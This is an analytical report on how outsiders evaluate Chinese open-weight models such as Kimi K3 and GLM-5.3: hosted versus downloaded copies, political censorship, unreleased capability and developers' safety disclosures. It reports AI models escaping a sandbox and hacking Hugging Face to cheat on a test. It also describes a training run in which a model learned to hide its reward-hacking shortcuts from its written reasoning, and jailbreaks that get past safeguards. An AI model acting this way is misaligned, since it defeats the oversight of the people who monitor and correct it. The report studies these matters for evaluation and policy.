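CAISI and UK AISI had to work differently with Kimi K3. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), announced the model on 16 July 2026, said it was available immediately through the company's apps and API, and promised the weights by 27 July. The two evaluators published their joint assessment on 23 July, so they must have tested a copy that someone else hosted or received the weights early.

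The institutes' assessment doesn't explain how they got access. It mentions only "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which led them to run a limited selection of cyber tests. They may have used Moonshot's API, another company's servers or a private arrangement. Without knowing which, readers can't tell what system prompt, filters or length limits applied.

The institutes published results from two tests. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. In UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

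Unlike CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the joint assessment has no results for biology, hijacking or general software engineering.

Having fewer tests also made K3's cyber result less certain. UK AISI and CAISI based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone and warn that the score has a larger margin of error than other models' scores. For GLM-5.2, CAISI could also use 285 hacking puzzles. If every task were equally informative, a score based on ExploitBench's 41 tasks would have a margin of error nearly three times as wide as one based on all 326 tasks.

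That margin of error covers only chance variation, not the possibility that K3 is unusually good or bad at building browser exploits compared with other kinds of hacking. The network test gives some evidence about other skills, but one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to about 45%.

Scores can also vary between test set-ups. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's earlier assessment. The difference is smaller than K3's eight-point lead, but large enough that a gap of two or three points isn't very meaningful.

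Successes on a hosted copy are stronger evidence of what the downloaded weights can do than failures are. If K3 completed the simulated attack on somebody else's server, the downloaded weights should be able to do it too, provided the host ran the same weights and added no special tools. If it failed, the cause could have been a setting that someone with the download could change. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so refusals probably don't explain its failures, but limits on reasoning or context might explain some of them.

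Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said in July that it intended to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. By late November, the institute's list of blog posts still showed only the joint assessment. The institute may have tested the download without publishing the results, but outsiders have no public comparison with its tests of hosted K3.

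The early assessment was still worth doing because it gave defenders a warning four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A full evaluation of the download would have been more reliable, but it would have come too late to influence the release.

### Censorship in the weights and in the app

Political censorship can come from the weights, from the service or from both. With R1, it comes from both.

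*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studies the censorship that remains when people run R1 on their own computers. The researchers first had to separate this censorship from ordinary safety refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the questions in an existing collection of sensitive questions about China, often because they asked for something harmful. So the researchers collected new questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded those that any of three comparison models flagged as unsafe.

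The researchers' final set contained about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. R1 gave a standard positive statement about China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the other 2.7%. It skipped its usual reasoning in both kinds of answer. For instance, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

These percentages describe how R1 censors political questions, but they don't measure how often it does so, because Naseh and colleagues kept only the questions that R1 censored.

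DeepSeek's app also has filters that run on the company's servers. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), they monitor questions and answers and interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The review prompt in DeepSeek's safety report also includes a rule that answers should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", so the same system that blocks help with cybercrime can enforce Chinese restrictions on speech.

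Someone with both the download and the app can often tell whether censorship comes from the weights or from the hosted service. If a local copy gives a stock answer without reasoning, the censorship must be in the weights. If the local copy answers normally but the app replaces the same answer after displaying part of it, the likely cause is a filter. If the app refuses from the start, the cause is harder to identify, because the refusal could come from the weights, a system prompt or a filter.

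The layers also differ in how easily people can remove them. Naseh and colleagues found a jailbreak that got past the local model's censorship in about 98% of cases, and other groups have changed how R1 answers by altering its weights. An app user who tried the same jailbreak would still face the filters on DeepSeek's servers.

Tests of the weights alone will thus tend to underestimate the censorship that app users experience. The studies above don't show by how much, because none gives paired rates for the local model and the app. DeepSeek did run its own paired tests, but they cover discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, not politics.

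The choice of language can matter just as much. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the model's answers agreed with. The model agreed with about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

CAISI probably ran its own copy of the weights, as it did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models. If so, the difference between languages comes from the model itself, not from a filter for users in China. An evaluator who asked only in English would have concluded that K2 Thinking was fairly uncensored, and would have been wrong about its answers in Chinese, even from a private copy.

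### Choosing which version to test

The bare model is the right model to test when the concern is misuse by people who download it, because they can leave out every filter the developer uses. For example, a government worried about exploits written with GLM-5.2 misses little by not testing Z.ai's app.

An evaluator who wants to learn what ordinary users are exposed to has to test the system those users have. For a company that runs K3 on its own servers, that means testing the weights with the company's own filters and instructions. Moonshot's logging doesn't matter there, because the company sends Moonshot no data. A student using the Kimi app depends on Moonshot's current model, filters and handling of personal data, and an evaluator can learn very little about those from the download.

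Evaluators can open accounts and test the app directly, but the results are less reliable than tests of the download because the developer can see the questions, may recognise the tester and can change the service the next day. Evaluators can at least send the same questions to the app and the download, in several languages, and record the dates. They should also count rejections separately from safe answers, as DeepSeek did in its main test, and repeat the comparison regularly, because earlier results may no longer hold.

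Neither the download nor the hosted service alone is enough to judge the developer's diligence. A company can protect its own customers well and still release dangerous weights. DeepSeek's filter shows that the company put some effort into its service, and it advises others who offer R1 to add a similar filter. But this advice won't stop someone who downloads R1 to misuse it.

It also matters whether DeepSeek knew, when it published R1's weights in January 2025, that jailbreaks would work on the bare model 85.9% of the time. Its safety report does not establish this. The report compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out later, and uses public benchmark results that the company recorded in April, so at least part of the comparison took place after the release. DeepSeek may have run the R1 tests earlier.

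## Estimating what the developer has not released

Evaluators who test both the download and the app may still miss a stronger model that the developer has not released. They cannot measure that model, but they can estimate how far ahead it is likely to be. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 makes it possible to check such estimates against what happened.

### Why a released model gives only a lower limit

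The argument has two steps:

measured score ≤ what the released weights can do ≤ what the developer can do

The first gap comes from weak elicitation, and more careful testing can narrow it. The second comes from whatever the developer has not published, so no test of the released weights can narrow it.

A developer's next model is the thing it is most likely to be holding back. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, GLM-5.2 was still the strongest Z.ai model outsiders could download.

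A company may also keep specialised versions for itself, as Moonshot does with the uncut version of K3.1 Pro and Google DeepMind does with its AI co-mathematician. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, marks the co-mathematician as unreleased and has no overall score for it. Other companies sell their best model only as a service, which at least lets outsiders prompt it.

Finally, a developer can use more computing power on each task. K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten runs. At that rate, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. This advantage does not depend on anything secret, since anyone with the weights can buy extra attempts, but a developer with thousands of chips can easily exceed an evaluator's budget.

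### What the published gap measures

Many reports describe how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI bases its general figures on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the two government institutes use their own tests.

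| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
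| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | About 3 months |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs. UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

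All of these figures compare published models, and both sides have unpublished ones. The gap between what the companies have internally is

internal gap = published gap + closed developer's unseen lead − open developer's unseen lead

with everything measured in months of progress. Suppose the published gap is four months. If an American company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one and a Chinese company's is one month ahead, the internal gap is seven months. If those leads are the other way round, it is one month. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports a caution from Epoch AI that closed developers probably make the gap look too small by keeping their most advanced models out of the comparison. That is plausible, but it concerns the American side, and an evaluator of Z.ai mostly needs to know Z.ai's own unseen lead, which none of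 the figures in the table measures.

### Putting a number on the unseen lead

The simplest method is to guess how many months ahead the internal model is and multiply by the usual rate of progress. If the frontier rises 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a three-month lead equals 14 × 3/12, or 3.5 points. Z.ai gained about that much between GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.1 in April, when its score rose from 146.6 to 149.9.

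A lead of 3.5 points is small compared with the uncertainty in the index. Epoch's range for GLM-5.1, 147.6 to 157.1, is more than nine points wide. An evaluator could therefore ignore a three-month lead in general capability without adding much to the existing error.

The conversion from months to points is shaky. Epoch AI equates a four-month lag with eight points, or two points a month, but at 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The index rises in jumps when companies release new models, which may explain part of the mismatch. The three-month lead would be worth six points at two points a month, but 3.5 at 14 points a year.

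The number of months is harder to establish than the rate, but past release dates give a rough idea. Z.ai released or announced six main versions of its model from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, at intervals of 51 to 83 days, averaging about nine weeks. Shortly before each announcement, the company probably had a model about nine weeks ahead of its published one. On Epoch's index, the first three versions after GLM-4.6 scored an average of 2.9 points higher than the version before them.

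But release dates do not show when training ended. Outsiders can see only the part of the delay between a model's announcement and the release of its weights, which was scheduled to last 11 to 14 days for K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro. Any time the companies spent testing the finished models before announcing them adds to the delay. A company may also abandon its usual schedule for the model that worries it most, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

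Computing supply might set an upper limit on what a developer could be holding back. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If Moonshot had access to only slightly more chips than it needed for K2.5, it could hardly be hiding a model trained on GPT-5's scale. But outsiders don't know how many chips Moonshot has or rents abroad. A developer can also make a large advance without training a new model from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

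Statements by staff can be informative, but staff have reasons to exaggerate. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, Z.ai's founder predicted that an open model would rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, and another Chinese company, 360 Technology, said it had its own version of Mythos. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January at a value of $7 billion, and CAISI notes that it was worth about $65 billion by mid-July. The founder's forecasts need independent support because so much of the company's value depends on expectations.

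The listing also helps because public companies must file accounts. These can show revenue, research spending and sometimes computing costs, and executives face penalties for falsifying them. A sharp rise in computing spending would suggest a large training run, though it could also come from serving more customers. The accounts also appear months after the spending.

### Testing July's conclusions against events

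In July, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models at cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Five weeks after the date on CAISI's report, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it scored 54.4%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

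Z.ai's score and CAISI's may not be strictly comparable, but other evaluators found a large improvement too. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits had more than doubled from its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI tested the model on security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had made public but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

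*Beijing's AI Playbook*, by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, cites an unnamed American developer that found the new model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. The description matches an analysis that Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published on 29 September. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the main result was that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

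Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when open-weight models look dangerous, so the comparison with Mythos Preview would be more convincing if it came from a neutral source.

CAISI, part of NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Both Fasano and colleagues and the House committees cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That finding compares GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models but not with Mythos Preview.

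Some broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Epoch's figure for its lag in cyber is six to seven months. Counted back from August, that would make it comparable to closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out in April. GLM-5.3 got the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leaders, AsiaOne reports, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. So GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not necessarily at running long attacks.

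CAISI's conclusion about GLM-5.2 was still correct, since it described one specific set of weights. But a reader who took it as a conclusion about Z.ai would have been badly wrong by mid-August, and perhaps in July if GLM-5.3 was already in training. The July results for Kimi K3 would also have misled that reader, since GLM-5.3 passed Kimi K3's ExploitBench score about three weeks later.

An estimate based on index points would not have helped much in predicting that a model's ability to write exploits was about to double. GLM-5.3 came 59 days after GLM-5.2, and at 14 points a year the frontier rises only 2.3 points in that time.

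An estimate based on the lag in months would have done better. CAISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber. If that lag held, Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in August, which is roughly what happened in exploit-building. The lag hardly changed, but the American model four months ahead was now much more dangerous. UK AISI had warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

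Evaluators who estimate an unseen lead should therefore check which closed models came out during the months they are adding and what those models can do. One successful forecast is weak support for a rule, and the lag varies between tests, but this check would at least have led evaluators to consider Mythos Preview.

Z.ai may not have foreseen the jump either. It called the new cyber capabilities "emergent", and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company did not set out to more than double the previous model's ExploitBench score. If the jump surprised Z.ai, even full access to its plans in June would not have let outsiders predict it.

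GLM-5.3 starts from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download in June. Z.ai produced the newer model with more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. A well-funded attacker with suitable training tasks could have tried something similar without waiting for Z.ai. An evaluator could have tried it too. Training GLM-5.2 further on exploit-building might have given an early warning, though probably at far greater cost than an ordinary evaluation.

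None of this shows how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, saw little public evidence of serious attacks using the model more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims often don't know which model an attacker used and a month is a short time.

### Risks before release

An unreleased model can cause harm while outside evaluators have no way to test it. In the clearest case so far, in July 2026, models from the American company OpenAI broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face in order to cheat. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the models included one more capable than any OpenAI had released by then. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards to see what the models could do.

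A Chinese developer testing a strong internal model could have a similar accident. Tests of the developer's published weights would give some warning, particularly if they showed a tendency to ignore instructions, as Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 did. But they could not show how capable the internal model was or how well the developer had isolated it.

Stealing a model gives the thief a much shorter advantage if the developer plans to release the weights than if it never intends to publish them. Someone who stole GLM-5.3 in the first week of August, for example, would have had it about four weeks before everybody else. In both cases the thief gets the model without filters or monitoring, and defenders may not know that they need to prepare. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 so that they could evaluate it, which helps defenders but also gives more people a chance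 to leak it.

A company's internal use of its best model for research may matter most in the long run. The model can write code, generate training tasks and run experiments for the next one, and the released files contain no record of this. If such use made the company's research 20% faster, it would gain an extra 2.4 months of progress in a year, and its unseen lead could grow while its public releases still looked ordinary.

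### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential, so an outside evaluator would not see them.

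The law does not exempt foreign companies, but its thresholds probably exclude most Chinese ones for now. The duties on internal use apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. If it kept doubling, it would pass $500 million in 2028. Alibaba's revenue is already far above $500 million, but Epoch speculatively estimates that its Qwen3-Max was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, 15% of the threshold. Newer models may be closer.

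New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and similar duties. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would not apply to a model that runs only inside a laboratory in Beijing.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Epoch estimates that Qwen3-Max exceeds this threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, and signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to start doing so during development. But a company that only uses a model internally, outside Europe, has not placed it on the European market. European regulators could question Moonshot about K3,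 but they would have much weaker grounds to ask about a successor it has never offered to anyone.

Enforcement would be difficult even where these laws apply. A state government can fine a company with offices and customers in its territory, but it has little power over one that only uploads a file from abroad. For now, regulators may learn something about OpenAI and Anthropic from Western rules on internal use, but those rules are almost no help in estimating what Z.ai or Moonshot has in-house.

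### Closed Chinese models and Beijing's plans

Alibaba has been the main example of a Chinese company keeping strong models closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as available only through an API. Alibaba's policy seems to have changed since, or at least to vary by model. A WIRED article from August 2026, reposted by traeai, counts Qwen 3.8 Max among China's recent open-weight releases. Z.ai and Moonshot have also published the weights of their flagship models.

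A closed model isn't necessarily much stronger than an open-weight one. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of an open-weight Qwen3 model that the company had released two months earlier. The comparison slightly favors the open model, because it was trained to reason at length and Qwen3-Max was not. The closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released a few weeks later, scored 151.6. In these two cases, an evaluator who tested only the open-weight models would have missed very little. The risk is that a company closes a model because it is unusually capable, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview.

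Z.ai's two-week delay was a small step in that direction. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights.

The Chinese government could close far more models at once. Uren wrote in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Uren expected the period of frequent, highly capable open releases to end. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee still said only that Beijing had reportedly considered the plan. Moonshot and Z.ai released the weights of K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro after the first reports, so any such discussions had not stopped the leading companies from publishing by early November.

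The companies' own commitment to openness may also be temporary. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that the company needed to be open "right now" for people to use its models, which allows for a different policy once they do.

If the releases stopped, Western evaluators would keep every model they had already downloaded, but those models would become a worse guide to the developers' current models each month. If progress continued at 14 points a year, the last public release would be 14 points behind after one year, four times the error from a three-month lead. Evaluators would then have to rely mainly on Chinese companies' hosted services, if they still had access, and on indirect evidence from spending, chips and staff statements.

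## Finding out what the developer's own safety tests showed

Even when a developer releases its best model, it knows far more about that model than outsiders can learn from the weights. Outside evaluators can test GLM-5.3's weights, but they have to rely on Z.ai to learn how it trained the model, what its own tests showed before release and why it decided to publish the weights.

### What a developer learns before release

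Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's closed models, covers some tests that outsiders could run if they had the weights, such as tests of whether the model can help with hacking or chemical weapons. It also includes findings that depend on information from inside the company. For example, Google assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although AI had taken over some parts of the work.

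Developers also test versions that they never release. A last round of training can change what a model will do, so results from an earlier version may not apply to the published one. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, includes a table showing whether companies ran their final safety tests on the version they released. Some companies said they had, but several entries read "Not Mentioned".

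Companies rarely publish objections to their own safety work. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its model card for gpt-oss lists the recommendations it did not adopt as well as those it did.

The developer's internal findings are most useful for rare failures. Suppose a model deletes a user's files once in 100,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tasks has a 3% chance of seeing it. If the evaluator knew from the developer's notes that the deletion happens when a backup fails halfway through, they could set up that situation and reproduce the failure quickly. Without the notes, the evaluator will probably think the model is safer than it is.

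### A training accident at Google

Google also disclosed a mistake in a training run that penalised a model for reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For instance, a coding model might make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

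*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, leaving 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large one, even though the model would have been taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many unmentioned.

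Google could identify the cause by comparing two similar runs. In the second, Google hid the model's reasoning from scoring, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first run, although there were only two runs and Google describes the first as small.

Outsiders could not have discovered any of this from published weights, because the run was not part of any model Google put into production. If Google had released the final weights anyway, an evaluator could have set tasks that allowed shortcuts, compared the solutions with the reasoning, and found that the model hid about a third of the shortcuts it took. But the evaluator would not have known that the share had once been 11.2%, and would have had no second run for comparison. As far as the evaluator could tell, the model might have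 learned this behavior from another model's edited reasoning, or become able to plan a shortcut without writing it down. Intermediate checkpoints, like those Ai2 publishes for Olmo 3, would have shown when the behavior developed, but the evaluator would have needed the scoring code to learn why.

The cause affects how far people can trust a model's reasoning. Companies that run K3 or GLM-5.3 as agents can read everything the model writes before it acts, and may use that text to catch misbehaviour. If the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, innocent-looking reasoning is much less reassuring. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Outsiders can't tell from the weights whether Moonshot or Z.ai has made the same mistake, and either company could have done so without noticing.

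A developer's knowledge is also limited by the tests that exist at the time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Evaluators who have downloaded an old model can run a new test on it even if the developer has withdrawn it from its own service.

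### How much developers publish

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model, and checked whether they were available by launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures.

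| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for the specific model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result for the specific model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The middle two rows follow from the published totals of 31 releases with a matched result and 813 with no disclosure.

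The companies averaged 95 releases each, so the count must include many minor versions. A developer that offers a model in eight sizes and publishes safety results for the largest might get credit for only one release in eight. The count also weights a small model from 2021 the same as GLM-5.3. Disclosure could therefore be better for the most important models, but the overall percentages don't show whether it is. SemiAnalysis also couldn't count tests that companies ran privately.

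*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, avoids the problem of minor versions by counting model families. It reviews how developers tested 37 open-weight families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It argues that most existing tests were designed for closed models and miss the extra risks of publishing weights, and it proposes four approaches to testing for those risks. Only one family met the standard for all four, and most met it for none. This is a stricter measure than SemiAnalysis's, because a developer could publish many safety scores without having tested for the risks of open release.

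Late results are also a bigger problem for open-weight models. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 came out long after the weights, too late to influence the decision to release them. American companies have been late too. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published a safety report weeks after releasing that model, and they cite a governance expert who called the report "meager". But Google still controlled Gemini 2.5 Pro and could have restricted it if the findings had been bad enough.

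Not all American companies are more open than Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) places Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. All five companies in the lower group, including the American companies xAI and Meta, have major gaps in what they disclose about risk assessment. The institute also criticised Anthropic for omitting a human uplift trial from its latest risk assessment. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

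### Three explanations for silence

When a company publishes no safety results, it may have run no tests, kept the results private, or shared them only with a regulator.

Silence alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because so many developers are silent. Suppose that careful developers publish no safety test results for 90% of their releases, and careless ones publish none for 99%. If an evaluator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, one release without results should raise the chance that it is careless only from 50% to 52%. Published results would be much more informative, and with the same invented figures would raise the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 91%.

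*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in model evaluation, recommends reporting a model's measured behaviour separately from how much its developer discloses. That makes sense here too, because GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking does not depend on whether Z.ai measured it.

Chinese companies could skip many safety tests without breaking any rule. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the law professor Zhang Linghan has explained that China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reporting to the government. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) found that China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly represented the country abroad and did not seem set up to test frontier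 models independently.

However, other Chinese organisations test models without publishing full results. In July 2025, CAICT, a research academy linked to the Chinese government, released safety assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But according to ChinAI, CAICT mostly doesn't name the models in its results.

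Outsiders can still work out a little from the totals. Only four models got one of the two lowest risk ratings, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. The totals don't settle how the four GLM models did, since all four could have had low ratings or two of them could have been the high-risk models. CAICT also reports that harmful answers from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack. CAICT doesn't give the original rate, so that could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

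DeepSeek has also mentioned tests without giving results. In a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, the company says it screens training data for personal information and conducts tests before using the data.

Developers may give some test results only to officials. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a Chinese safety standard for generative AI that supports registration, testing and evaluation. The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A developer could therefore have sent officials detailed results on what its app says about politics without testing whether the released model can write exploits, in which case even a complete copy of that submission might not help a Western evaluator much.

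| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran no test | Consistent accounts from former staff, no testing team or budget, no records when a court or regulator demands them | Staff may not know about every test |
| It kept the results private | Test logs from before release, a contract with an outside tester, a safeguard aimed at a specific weakness | The test may have covered an earlier version |
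| It gave them only to a regulator | Confirmation from the regulator, or a registration record that lists the tests | The tests may have covered only the app |

A developer could make it easier to establish what its safety tests showed without publishing sensitive results. At release, it could post a hash of its test report, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any edit to the file would change the code. If a dispute arose, the developer could show the report to an auditor, who would recalculate the code and confirm that the same report existed on the release date. The auditor would still have to check that the tests were sound and that the developer had not posted codes for several reports, planning to show only the most flattering one.

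### What Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues write that before release, developers should attack their own models as a capable outsider would, by fine-tuning them for harmful tasks or editing their weights, and measure the worst that the altered models can do. They also say developers should give auditors full access to the weights and the models' internal activity.

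Developers should then compare the results with what people can already do using other tools and models. A release that would exceed the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simpler checks. The developer should retest a model after any material change, including changes to its post-training. GLM-5.3 would clearly have needed retesting, since Z.ai says all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training.

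The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can release the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access. In the red zone, it should suspend or postpone the release.

Tse and colleagues also call for developers to release detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. Developers should disclose whether a model uses extended reasoning, whether safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risks the monitoring misses. These disclosures would help, but a developer could make all of them accurately without mentioning that it had penalised the reasoning during training.

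The framework leaves out loss-of-control risk, the danger that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot stop. Tse and colleagues argue that there is no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes this risk worse than offering it as a closed service would. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They also adopt the loss-of-control limits from a companion framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

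The argument is reasonable if the question is whether to publish the weights or keep them closed, but an evaluator also needs to know how risky the model itself is. A tendency to hide shortcuts, for example, could be dangerous whether or not the weights are published. The argument is also in some tension with the framework's account of accidents. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a popular open-weight model, including an ability to game monitoring after deployment, can spread to many products, and that the developer cannot make users install a fix. This seems to be one way open release could make loss of control worse.

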